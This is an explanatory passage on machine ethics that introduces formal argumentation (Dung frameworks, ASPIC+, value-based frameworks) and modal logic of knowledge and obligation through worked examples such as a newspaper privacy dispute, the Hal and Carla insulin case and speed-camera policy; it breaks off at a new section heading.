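# Representing agents' knowledge and obligations in formal argumentation for machine ethics

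## What are machine ethics, formal argumentation and modal logic?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build artificial agents that take ethical considerations into account when they make decisions. It differs from computer ethics, which mostly concerns how people ought to use machines. A related project is ethical decision support, which builds software that helps a person reason about an ethical choice but leaves the choice to that person. For example, a program might give a hospital committee the reasons for and against continuing a treatment. Both machine ethics and ethical decision support need to represent moral reasons in a form that a computer can process.

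One approach in artificial intelligence uses two tools from logic. Formal argumentation represents reasons as arguments that attack one another, and gives rules for calculating which arguments a reasoner can accept together. Modal logic adds symbols for statements such as "the nurse knows that the patient is allergic" or "the doctor ought to tell the family".

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

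The philosopher James Moor drew the field's best-known distinction, between implicit and explicit ethical agents, in a 2006 article and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks that the funds are there, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. Its designers thought about honesty and theft, but nothing inside the machine represents either. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three ranked laws before they act: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Such an agent acts *from* ethics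 and not merely according to it, though Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be one of degree.

Asimov's laws also show what can go wrong with a short list of rules. Moor points out that the first law, taken literally, could send a household robot out to protect strangers, or make it obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. The rule is usually sensible, but it needs exceptions that nobody wrote down in advance.

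Moor also proposed a way to judge explicit agents. Because people disagree about the right answers in ethics, comparing a robot's decisions with human ones is a limited test, and Moor thought it more convincing to ask the robot for its justifications and assess those. Decision support, which Moor counts as part of the field, needs justifications too. Someone could reasonably want to choose her own next meal even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it for her. If the user keeps the decision, she needs the software to give her reasons she can inspect.

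### Arguments that attack one another

Formal argumentation suits both requirements because it handles rules with exceptions and gives reasons for its conclusions. Yu, van der Torre and Markovich define it in *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation* as a process of "representing, managing and (sometimes) resolving conflicts". The conflicts can be moral, as in the example that opens Prakken's *Computational Argumentation* (2025), where two people disagree about whether a newspaper may publish a fact about a politician's health.

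The first speaker argues that health belongs to a person's private life, that P does not agree to publication, and that newspapers may not publish private information without the person's agreement, so the newspaper may not report P's disease. The second speaker accepts all these premises, including the moral principle, but rejects the conclusion, arguing that P is a cabinet minister whose disease might affect P's work, that the disease therefore has public significance, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first speaker grants all of this too, but replies that the disease is unlikely to affect P's work and that the privacy principle takes priority in such cases.

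In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Anyone who accepts the first speaker's premises must therefore accept the conclusion, whatever the second speaker adds. But in the dispute, the conclusion holds after the first speech, fails after the second and holds again after the third. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. In argumentation, a conclusion can fail this way because new information can supply a counterargument, although it never removes an existing argument.

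Which arguments survive then depends on the whole pattern of attacks. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, studied that pattern on its own and ignored everything else about arguments. Dung's argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation stating which argument attacks which. An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated rule. For any set of arguments *S*:

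- *S* is *conflict-free* if no member of *S* attacks a member of *S*.
- *S* *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of *S* attacks the attacker.
- *S* is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
- *S* is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

The *grounded extension* comes from a procedure. Write F(*S*) for the set of all arguments that *S* defends. Start with the empty set, apply F, apply F again to the result, and continue until nothing changes. In a finite framework this always ends, and the set it ends with is the grounded extension. (In general, Dung defines it as the smallest set that F leaves unchanged.)

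A chain of three arguments illustrates the definitions. Suppose the newspaper's editor wants to know whether P has agreed to publication.

- A: P's spokesman says that P agrees, so P agrees.
- B: According to a letter, P dismissed the spokesman last week, so the spokesman's word no longer counts as P's.
- C: The letter is a forgery, so nothing follows from it.

```
C  →  B  →  A
```

Nothing attacks C, so the empty set defends it, and F(∅) = {C}. C attacks the only attacker of A, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again gives the same set, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. The admissible sets are ∅, {C} and {A, C}. The set {A} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks B. The largest admissible set, {A, C}, is the only preferred extension, so both rules give the same result and the editor may rely on the spokesman. C puts A back in force by removing the argument against it. Prakken calls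 this effect reinstatement and illustrates it with a bird, a penguin and an unreliable observation.

Before anyone mentions priorities, the original dispute consists of two arguments that attack each other. The privacy argument, D, concludes that the paper may not publish, and the public-interest argument, E, concludes that it may.

```
D  ⇄  E
```

Now both arguments have an attacker, and the empty set attacks nothing, so F(∅) = ∅. The procedure stops at its first step, and the grounded extension is empty. But the set {D} is admissible because it is conflict-free and D attacks its only attacker. The set {E} is admissible for the same reason. The set {D, E} is not conflict-free, so there are two preferred extensions, {D} and {E}. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican.

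This is a dilemma, which *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) defines as a choice between two options that each have ethical reasons behind them but cannot both be carried out. The two preferred extensions correspond to the two options, and the empty grounded extension corresponds to the lack of a winner. Boissier and colleagues add that each option will bring some regret. The graph does not represent this regret, since the argument E is out once a reasoner picks {D}.

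According to Prakken, how to reason at such a point depends on the task. A judge deciding on guilt should reason sceptically and accept only conclusions that hold however the open conflicts are resolved. A software agent with two conflicting goals can reason credulously, picking one extension and acting on it to achieve at least one goal. An ethical agent fits neither description very well. It usually has to act, since doing nothing is also a choice, but choosing at random between {D} and {E} hardly gives it a moral reason for its action.

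Sceptical reasoning over preferred extensions can sometimes give advice without resolving the dilemma. If D and E both attack a new argument G, and G attacks another new argument H, the grounded extension is still empty, but the preferred extensions are now {D, H} and {E, H}. H belongs to both, so sceptical reasoning over preferred extensions recommends it however the dilemma is resolved, while the grounded extension does not. Prakken declines to call either result the right one, and instead distinguishes different senses in which a reasoner can be justified in accepting H.

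### What goes into an argument

Dung's arguments are points in a graph, and whoever draws the graph must decide which arguments attack which. In structured argumentation, each argument consists of premises and rules, and the attacks follow from the arguments' content. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) presents the best-known version, ASPIC+, in tutorial form. The user supplies a logical language, premises and rules. Some premises are axioms, which cannot be attacked, and the rest are ordinary premises, which can. A strict rule (written →) guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule (written ⇒) creates only a presumption in favour of it. Any premise on its own counts as an argument, and applying a rule to arguments for everything on its left produces a larger argument for what is on its right.

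The privacy argument needs two ordinary premises, "the fact concerns P's health" and "P does not agree to publication", and two rules:

```
concerns health                    →  private
private, P does not agree          ⇒  the paper may not publish
```

An opponent can attack the argument in three ways. *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise, for example by arguing that P does agree because P signed a release last month. *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule by arguing for its opposite, as the public-interest argument does. *Undercutting* attacks the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose that P has already discussed the illness on television, and that the privacy rule does not cover what people have themselves made public. This removes one reason for thinking that the paper may not publish, without being an argument that it may. To allow undercutting, ASPIC+ lets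 the user give each defeasible rule a name in the logical language, so that an argument can have "this rule does not apply here" as its conclusion.

Strict steps cannot be attacked in any of these three ways. In Modgil and Prakken's example, John was in Holland Park one morning, so he was in London, because the park is in London. A witness who met John in Amsterdam at that hour gives us a reason to doubt that he was in the park, but not that people in Holland Park are in London. In the newspaper case, someone who accepts that the fact concerns P's health, and that health is private by definition, cannot attack "private" directly and has to attack an earlier part of the argument.

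ASPIC+ also distinguishes attacks from defeats, which are attacks that succeed once preferences are taken into account. An undercutting attack always succeeds. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the part of the argument it targets is strictly stronger than the attacker. The arguments and their defeats then form a Dung framework, to which the definitions above apply. D and E rebut each other, so they form the two-argument cycle unless one ranks above the other. If D, the privacy argument, ranks higher, only D's defeat of E remains, and the grounded extension is {D}. In many ethical applications the ranking comes from values such as privacy or public information, which different audiences order differently.

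There is more than one way to turn a ranking of rules into a ranking of whole arguments, and the choice can change the conclusion. Modgil and Prakken discuss a person who snores in a university library. Snoring is presumably misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave. But the snorer is a professor, and the library may not deny access to professors. Suppose the rule about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors, which in turn outranks the generalisation that snoring is misbehaviour. Suppose also that the premise about snoring is less certain than the one about the professorship. The argument for denying access then wins under a last-link comparison, which uses only the final defeasible rule in each argument, but loses under a weakest-link comparison, which uses every uncertain premise and rule.

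For norms, some writers favour the last link because they see the real conflict as being between the two rules about access. When the rules are factual generalisations instead, the opposite choice seems more intuitive. For example, a person born in Scotland is presumably Scottish and so presumably likes whisky, but if they also love fitness, they presumably do not. In this case, doubt about the early steps ought to weaken every conclusion that depends on them. Most ethical arguments contain an uncertain inference about the facts followed by a rule about what to do, so neither comparison is an obvious choice for machine ethics.

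### Knowledge, belief and obligation in possible worlds

A modal operator is a symbol placed before a sentence to qualify it, for example to say that an agent knows it or that it is obligatory. Logicians usually explain these operators through possible worlds, or ways things could be. *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic* (Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. A model has a set of worlds, a list of which basic sentences are true in each world, and a set of arrows between worlds for each operator. The sentence □p ("box p") is true at a world if p is true at every world that an arrow from it points to. The sentence ◇p ("diamond p") is true if p is true at one or more of those worlds. Different interpretations of the arrows give different operators.

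For knowledge, an arrow labelled with an agent leads to each world the agent cannot rule out. Let p be "P has agreed to publication", and take two worlds, w1 where p is true and w2 where it is false. The editor has not heard whether P has agreed.

```
   ↻                        ↻
  w1: p  ◄─── editor ───►  w2: not p
```

Suppose w1 is the actual world, and the editor's arrows lead from w1 to w1 and w2. "The editor knows that p" is false at w1 because p is false at w2, and "the editor knows that not-p" is false at w1 because p is true there. So P has agreed, but the editor does not know whether P has. The editor also does not know whether p at w2. Since this is true at every world the editor can reach, the editor knows that they do not know whether p.

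With a second agent, P, the model can also represent what one agent knows about another's knowledge. P can tell the two worlds apart, so P's arrows lead from each world only to itself. P knows that p at w1 and that not-p at w2, so in both worlds P knows whether p. The editor therefore knows that P knows whether p, which matters morally because the editor could simply ask P.

In a model of knowledge, each world needs an arrow to itself, shown as a loop in the drawing, because an agent can never correctly rule out the world it is in. If p is true at every world that arrows from the actual world reach, then p is true at the actual world too. Knowledge therefore implies truth, a principle that logicians label T, written □p → p.

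Belief does not obey this rule, because an agent can believe something false. Suppose the editor is convinced that P agreed, so the editor's arrows from both worlds lead only to w1. At w2, the editor then believes p even though p is false. For belief, logicians usually make the weaker requirement that at least one arrow leaves each world. The corresponding principle, D, is □p → ◇p, and it rules out an agent believing both p and not-p.

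For obligation, the arrows lead to the acceptable worlds, those in which everybody does what they ought. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of these worlds and permitted if it is true in at least one. Principle D again holds if there is at least one acceptable world, since whatever is true in all of them is then true in at least one. Obligation therefore implies permission. Principle T must be dropped because the actual world may not be acceptable, and including T would make it impossible to violate an obligation. If the paper ought not to print P's diagnosis but does, it still has the obligation and has failed to meet it.

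One limitation of all these models is that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no editor or machine does. Another is that D rules out opposite obligations. If the paper ought to publish, then it is permitted to publish, so it cannot also be obliged not to. A single model of obligation therefore cannot represent a moral dilemma of this kind, but argumentation can, as two arguments that conclude opposite obligations and belong to different extensions.

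ASPIC+ leaves the choice of logical language to the user, so a modeller can write premises and rules with modal operators. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the cases. For example, two editors might both print P's diagnosis against P's wishes, one because he believed a spokesman who said that P had agreed, the other despite having P's refusal in writing. If each case is reduced to the argument "this publication violated P's privacy" and the arguments that attack it, the two graphs may be identical, though few people would judge the two editors alike. This raises the question of what people must be able to state in an argument before a machine can reason ethically with it.

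## How do values settle a conflict between arguments?

The newspaper dispute left a reasoner with two acceptable sets of arguments, {D} and {E}, and no reason to prefer either. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) provides a reason by assigning each argument a value and using a ranking of the values to determine which attacks succeed. A value is a social or moral purpose, such as privacy or public information. Trevor Bench-Capon introduced the idea in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) and developed it over the next two decades, often with Katie Atkinson.

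### Why reasonable people disagree about actions

The idea draws partly on the philosopher Chaim Perelman, who studied legal argument. He held that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They disagree about which rule applies, which ends matter and how to interpret the facts, so an argument's success depends partly on its audience. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's income tax cuts for the highly paid. Party conferences, full of high earners, accepted the argument that people deserve to keep more of what they earn. Most voters did not pay the higher rate, so the government told them instead that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

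The other philosopher, John Searle, used the notion of direction of fit to explain why such disagreement can be rational. A belief about the present or the past has to fit the world. There is only one world, so enough information should settle what to believe, regardless of what anyone wants. When people make decisions, they instead try to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and two people with the same information can prefer different ones.

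Bench-Capon and Atkinson use themselves as an example. Trevor wants to fly to a conference in Paris because the plane is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can deny what the other says. If Katie cares more about comfort than speed, she can choose the train and still agree that the plane is quicker.

A modeller who thinks some rankings of moral values are indefensible can leave them out of the set of audiences, so the formalism does not require treating ethics as a matter of taste.

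### From attack to defeat

Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, defines a VAF as a finite set of arguments, an attack relation in which no argument attacks itself, a set of values, a function val that gives each argument one value, and a set of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values. Defeat is then relative to an audience:

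*x* defeats *y* for an audience if *x* attacks *y* and the audience does not rank val(*y*) above val(*x*).

An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. We find what an audience accepts by deleting the attacks that fail and applying Dung's definitions to what remains. In the newspaper dispute, an audience that ranks privacy above public information accepts {D}, and one with the opposite ranking accepts {E}.

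An argument can still be accepted when its attack on another argument fails. Suppose "cameras intrude on privacy" attacks "cameras would save lives", but not the reverse. An audience that puts life first accepts both arguments. It acts on the second and keeps the first as a reason it has overridden. This comes closer to the regret that accompanies a dilemma than simply choosing {D} does.

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if, for every audience, it belongs to all of that audience's preferred extensions. It is *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs to at least one preferred extension for at least one audience, and *indefensible* if no audience has a preferred extension that contains it. Unattacked arguments are always objectively acceptable, but some attacked ones are too. Take three arguments in a cycle:

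```
x (life)  →  y (life)  →  z (property)  →  x
```

Without values, the only preferred extension is empty. If life ranks first, z's attack on x fails, so x is accepted, y is rejected and z is accepted. If property ranks first, y's attack on z fails, so z is accepted, x is rejected and y is accepted. The two audiences disagree about x and y, but both accept z.

### Facts come first

Some arguments in a practical dispute concern only facts. If there is a train strike, Katie cannot take the train however much she values comfort. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give factual arguments the value *truth* and require every audience to rank truth first. Otherwise Katie could dismiss the argument that no trains are running by ranking comfort above truth, which would be wishful thinking. The rule follows from direction of fit, since preferences do not determine what is true.

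A ranking of values also cannot resolve a factual dispute. If there is one report that the trains are running and another that they are not, both arguments carry the value "truth", and each defeats the other for every audience. Bench-Capon advises resolving such conflicts before appealing to values, because otherwise a person who does not want to be persuaded can choose whichever version of the facts suits them.

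### One answer for each audience

Once the facts are settled, a VAF can guarantee an audience exactly one preferred extension, and a non-empty one, which Dung's frameworks in general cannot. Bench-Capon proves this for any audience that ranks all the values without ties, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
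2. No cycle survives. Any cycle contains at least two values, so consider the one that the audience ranks lowest. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with that value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. This attack fails, so step 1 has deleted it and broken the cycle.
3. Some argument now has no attacker. Otherwise we could walk backwards from attacker to attacker for ever. In a finite framework, this walk would eventually return to an argument it had already visited and so trace out a cycle.
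4. Every preferred extension contains all the unattacked arguments and none of the arguments they defeat. Accept the unattacked arguments and delete the ones they defeat.
5. The remaining arguments still contain no cycle, so repeat steps 3 and 4 until none are left. No step involved a choice, so there is only one preferred extension, and step 3 guarantees that it contains something.

The result is also the grounded extension, so the choice between these two rules no longer matters. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attacks.

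Both conditions are necessary. If an audience has no view on whether privacy outranks public information, both attacks between D and E succeed and the dilemma remains. Bench-Capon regards single-value cycles as a sure sign of flawed reasoning. This is hard to accept in ethics, where many dilemmas set a value against itself. For example, a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to weigh one life against another.

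### Checking every audience

It is easy to determine whether one particular audience accepts an argument, but it can be hard to determine whether at least one audience does (subjective acceptance) or every audience does (objective acceptance). Audiences can rank *k* values in *k*! ways, which is 24 for four values and 3,628,800 for ten. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, report earlier proofs that subjective acceptance is NP-complete and objective acceptance is coNP-complete. A single ranking is enough to show that an argument is subjectively acceptable, or that it is not objectively acceptable, but finding such a ranking can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

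Their example has six arguments about a city development project, two each for sustainability, economics and traffic. Suppose we want an audience that accepts *a*, a sustainability argument. Its attacker, *b*, carries the same value, so another argument has to defeat *b*. Only *d*, an economics argument, attacks *b*, so economics must rank above sustainability. But *c*, also an economics argument, attacks *d*, and only the traffic argument *f* attacks *c*, so traffic must rank above economics. Only one of the six possible rankings meets both conditions, with traffic first, economics second and sustainability third.

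Kim and colleagues prove that both problems stay hard even if no value has more than two arguments and only one attack in the framework is between arguments with the same value. This disproved two conjectures that such restrictions would make the problems easy. The problems become easy if no value has more than two arguments and the arguments can also be split into two groups with no attacks within either group. Bench-Capon responds to the general difficulty by arguing that real disputes usually involve few values, and with two values there are only two rankings to check.

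### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The best-known example in this literature is a moral dispute that Bench-Capon took from the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is about whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything.

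In the 2002 version, Bench-Capon uses six arguments and two values:

- *Necessity* (life): a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- *Compensation* (property): Hal is justified only if he replaces what he took.
- *Poverty* (life): nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot replace it.
- *Theft* (property): even starvation is no defence to theft.
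- *Danger* (life): Carla may need the insulin, so Hal has put her life at risk.
- *Limit* (life): nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's.

```
Danger        →  Necessity
Compensation  →  Necessity, Danger
Poverty       →  Compensation
Theft         →  Poverty
Limit         →  Poverty
Necessity     →  Theft, Limit
```

Compensation attacks Danger because Carla is safe if Hal replaces the insulin in time.

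If the audience ranks life above property, Compensation's attack on Danger fails, so Danger has no successful attacker. Danger defeats Necessity, which leaves Theft and Limit undefeated. Limit then defeats Poverty, which leaves Compensation undefeated. The audience therefore accepts Danger, Theft, Limit and Compensation. If the audience ranks property above life, Poverty's attack on Compensation fails, and Compensation defeats both Necessity and Danger. The audience then accepts Compensation, Theft and Limit, and rejects Poverty.

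Both audiences therefore accept that Hal must replace the insulin and reject the claim that he may do anything to save himself. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. Dung's original framework, which has no values, already has {Compensation, Theft, Limit} as its only preferred extension, so the values contribute less to this result than they appear to.

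The values matter more in a variant where Carla is a pharmacist and does not need insulin herself. Without the argument Danger, Dung's framework has two preferred extensions, {Necessity, Poverty} and {Compensation, Theft, Limit}. An audience that puts life first accepts {Necessity, Poverty} and lets Hal take the insulin without paying, while one that puts property first accepts the other set.

A fact can have the same effect as changing Carla's job. In the 2003 version, Bench-Capon has Hal check that Carla has plenty of insulin. Adding this fact to the six arguments above would defeat Danger for every audience, and the verdicts would match those in the pharmacist case.

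### Where the values come from

So far the modeller has simply attached a value to each argument. Atkinson's argument scheme, a template for reasoning about what to do, shows where the value comes from:

> The circumstances are R. Action A would change them to S. This would achieve goal G and so promote value V. Therefore, we should do A.

The scheme separates three things that people often treat as one when they speak of a goal. The new circumstances are everything that will be true after the action, the goal is the part of them that the agent wants, and the value is the reason for wanting it. Trevor and Katie share the goal of being in Paris but disagree about the values that different ways of getting there promote.

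An argument of this form holds only presumptively. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) lists seventeen critical questions that an opponent can use to challenge it and sorts them into three stages of reasoning.

| Stage | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Would the action have these consequences (2)? Would they include the goal (3)? Would the goal promote the value (4)? Are the circumstances (12), the action (13), the consequences (14) and the goal (15) possible? Is the value a legitimate one (16)? |
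| Establishing the facts | Are the circumstances as described (1)? Will the other agents do their part (17)? |
| Choosing an action | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences (5), goal (6) or value (7)? Would a side effect demote the same value (8) or another one (9)? Would the action promote some other value (10)? Would it rule out an action that promotes some other value (11)? |

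People who disagree at the first stage understand the problem differently. If they understand it the same way but disagree at the second stage, more evidence can help. If they still disagree at the third stage, they rank values differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this to a court, which first decides what evidence is admissible, then what happened, and then the points of law.

To generate the arguments automatically, a program needs a model of what the agents can do. The AATS+V (an action-based alternating transition system with values) is a set of states, one of which is the initial state *q*₀, together with a set of agents and the actions available to each. A joint action *j* consists of one action by every agent, all performed at once and not necessarily in cooperation. Two functions complete the model:

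- τ(*q*, *j*) is the state that results when the agents perform *j* in state *q*.
- δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*) is +, − or =, depending on whether the move from *q* to *q*′ promotes value *v*, demotes it or leaves it alone.

The program checks every joint action *j* available in *q*₀. If *j* includes the agent's action α, the program has an argument for α when the move from *q*₀ to τ(*q*₀, *j*) has a + for some value, and an argument against α when it has a −. Question 17 is needed because the agent controls only its own part of *j*, so the same α can lead to different states. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, extended the model so that agents can also differ over what promotes a value. Other work has added norms to the model.

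### Speed cameras or education?

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) apply the whole method to a question of British road policy. Many motorists speed, too many people die on the roads, and privacy is intact. The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists may or may not slow down, and a third agent, "Nature", determines whether deaths fall. Three values are at stake: life, the government's budget, and freedom, which here mostly means privacy. The model also uses a fourth value, compliance with the speed limits.

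| Government | Motorists | Deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | keep speeding | unchanged | budget | freedom |
| Cameras | slow down | fall | life, compliance | freedom |
| Cameras | slow down | unchanged | compliance | freedom |
| Education | slow down | fall | life, compliance | budget |
| Education | keep speeding | fall | life | budget |

In the model, educated motorists handle their cars better, so education saves lives even if they keep speeding. The budget gain in the first row presumably comes from fines.

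The table gives three arguments for cameras (life, compliance and budget) and two for education (life and compliance). It also gives an argument against cameras, because they demote freedom, and one against education, because it demotes the budget. Each argument against a policy attacks the arguments for that policy. The life and compliance arguments for cameras attack those for education, and vice versa.

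Atkinson and Bench-Capon first address two factual doubts, whether motorists will slow down if there are cameras and whether deaths will fall if they do. They assume that the best evidence supports answering yes to both. This rules out the budget argument for cameras, which relied on motorists continuing to speed.

Now the values can decide. Nothing attacks the arguments from freedom and cost, so every audience accepts them, and an argument for a policy survives only if its value outranks the objection to that policy. Suppose that compliance ranks last. Both compliance arguments then fall. The life argument for cameras survives if life outranks freedom, and the life argument for education survives if life outranks budget. Only these two comparisons affect the verdict:

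| Life above freedom? | Life above budget? | Rankings of the top three values | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | budget > life > freedom | cameras |
| no | yes | freedom > life > budget | education |
| no | no | budget > freedom > life; freedom > budget > life | neither |
| yes | yes | life > freedom > budget; life > budget > freedom | tie |

The 2021 chapter differs in one case, where it states that the ranking freedom > budget > life > compliance leads to education. This does not follow from the chapter's own definition of defeat. Budget outranks life in that ranking, so the argument from cost defeats the life argument for education, and the government does nothing. The ranking that leads to education is freedom > life > budget > compliance.

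The tie in the last row is a single-value cycle, because both surviving arguments appeal to life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest choosing education, so that the argument from freedom is no longer accepted alongside a policy it opposes. But the argument from cost is then accepted alongside education, which it opposes. The suggestion makes sense only if freedom outranks budget, and even then it adds a rule that is not in the definition of defeat.

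Changing the facts can change the reason for a policy without changing the policy. If motorists would ignore the cameras, an audience with the ranking budget > life > freedom > compliance would still install them, but to raise money rather than to save lives. Most citizens would probably want to know which reason their government was acting on.

### Does the ranking do all the work?

A sceptic may object that the formal method only returns the ranking that someone put in. In the newspaper dispute, ranking privacy above public information more or less means siding with D. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a customer seeks a refund from a bank for unauthorised payments. Customer protection ranks first, and the paper notes that one can tell which party will be preferred before considering all the arguments. It is therefore reasonable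 to question what the bank's arguments contribute.

Objectively acceptable arguments do not depend on the ranking, so Hal must replace the insulin whichever value comes first. This answers the objection only in part, because which arguments are objectively acceptable depends on how finely the modeller divides the values. Kim and colleagues point out that if every argument has its own value, an argument is objectively acceptable only when nothing attacks it. Each argument in the newspaper dispute has its own value, so the objection still applies there.

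Hal's case also changes if we split the value "life" into Hal's life, assigned to Necessity and Poverty, and Carla's life, assigned to Danger and Limit. An audience that puts Hal's life first dismisses Danger's attack on Necessity, accepts Necessity and Poverty, and rejects Compensation, so Compensation is no longer objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss rankings that divide values by person, and call an agent selfish if it puts its own interests above everyone else's. The original agreement about Compensation therefore depended on the moral assumption that one life counts the same as another, which the modeller made by using a single value for both lives.

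A ranking of values commits an audience to more than one verdict. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) compares value-based argumentation frameworks (VAFs) with frameworks in which each context specifies separately whether each attack succeeds. In a VAF, an audience must treat every conflict between the same two values alike. In the pharmacist case, someone who ranks life above property in order to excuse Hal also has to reject Theft. Bench-Capon notes that this seems to permit a starving person to steal food. Anyone unhappy with that result has a reason to reconsider the ranking or look for a missing argument.

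Explicit rankings also show which comparison between values a disagreement depends on. Suppose two ministers argue about whether freedom matters more than the budget. If both rank life below these two values, they can stop, because neither cameras nor education will win whether freedom or the budget ranks higher. If only one of them ranks life above freedom, that is the comparison they need to discuss. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) measures how far audiences with different rankings agree.

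People can also argue about the ranking itself. In some extensions of the framework, a preference such as "life outranks property" is an argument that attacks an attack, and other arguments can attack it in turn. In law, precedent can support a preference. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) describes how a program might use *Keeble v Hickeringill*, an English case in which a man who made his living by catching ducks on his pond sued someone who had scared them away. He won although he had not yet caught the ducks, which suggests that courts value productive work above limiting litigation. The same preference would favour the fisherman in *Young v Hitchens*, whose rival slipped through the closing gap in his net and took the fish. But the fisherman lost, which shows that a court can decide not to follow a ranking that precedent supports.

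A ranking of values has limitations even if everyone agrees on it. It has no quantities, so if life outranks freedom, a tiny reduction in deaths justifies any loss of privacy. Atkinson and Wyner mention weights and ways of adding up several values as possible improvements. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses degrees of promotion and gives each agent a threshold below which an effect on a value does not count.

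The other limitation is that much depends on how the modeller draws the graph. In the 2002 version, Necessity is indefensible. In the 2003 version, the argument that Hal was justified is objectively acceptable once he has checked Carla's supply, mainly because compensation now counters the complaint that he violated her property rights, whereas in 2002 it attacked his justification directly. This difference does not come from how life and property are ranked.

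The 2002 paper also shows how a graph can blur the morally important distinction between what is true and what an agent knows. In a longer version of the pharmacist case, Bench-Capon adds the argument that Carla has plenty of insulin, and attacks it with the argument that Hal cannot know this. Hal's ignorance bears on whether we should blame him, but it does not change how much insulin Carla has. A VAF has no way to represent this distinction.

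## Why do ethical arguments need to mention knowledge, intention and duty?

Besides Hal's ignorance, a VAF leaves out what people intend, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and what they could have found out, all of which matter morally. Logicians have studied these notions mostly outside argumentation, and their examples show why each one matters.

### A duty that begins with a message

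In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a doctor, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma does not know this, so she has no duty yet to treat him. She acquires one when Sam's daughter Ann tells her. Sam was just as ill before Ann told Uma, so the duty cannot depend on his illness alone.

Their definition uses histories, which are sequences of events. Each agent observes only some of the events, and the modeller gives every complete history a value. An action is *good* at a given moment if all the best continuations from that moment include it. An agent has a duty to perform an action if the agent *knows* the action is good, meaning it is good in every history that fits what the agent has observed. Before Ann's visit, Uma's observations fit a history in which Sam is well and needs no treatment, but Ann's message rules that history out.

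It does so only if Ann cannot be lying. If the model includes histories in which Ann reports an illness that does not exist, Uma can have at most a justified belief that the illness exists, meaning that it exists in the most plausible histories that fit her observations. Pacuit and colleagues therefore define a default duty, which requires justified belief instead of knowledge and can be cancelled by new information. Suppose Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with the drug that usually works best, unaware that this patient is allergic to it. She has a default duty to give the drug until a nurse, Rebecca, tells her about the allergy. People and sensors are fallible, so almost all of a real agent's duties are default duties. Grossi et al. (2021) return to Uma and Sam with a logic in which either new information or a change in the facts can change a duty.

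If duties depend on knowledge, an agent can avoid them by staying ignorant. Pacuit and colleagues recognise that a hospital, for example, cannot excuse itself by pointing out that nobody noticed a patient's heart attack, because it has a duty to stay informed. But they treat this duty as a matter of designing good procedures and leave it outside their logic.

A duty to know is also hard to formalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* gives the example of a guard, Jones, who ought to know that someone is robbing the bank. Knowledge implies truth, so "Jones knows that someone is robbing the bank" implies "someone is robbing the bank". In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory, so someone ought to be robbing the bank. One way to avoid this conclusion is to replace the duty to know with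 a duty to act. Jones ought to check the cameras, and checking them does not imply that there is a robbery.

The definition has another problem when several agents could help. Pacuit and colleagues apply it to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. In the account they use, 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and one woman stopped her husband from calling the police because she assumed that 30 others had already called. The best histories were those in which *somebody* called. No single neighbour called in all of them, so no neighbour had even a default duty to call, although the group had a duty to act. This may explain why some 35 minutes passed before anyone called, but it is a poor rule to give to machines, because if three devices in a patient's home all detected a fall, none of them would have a duty to call for help.

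### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

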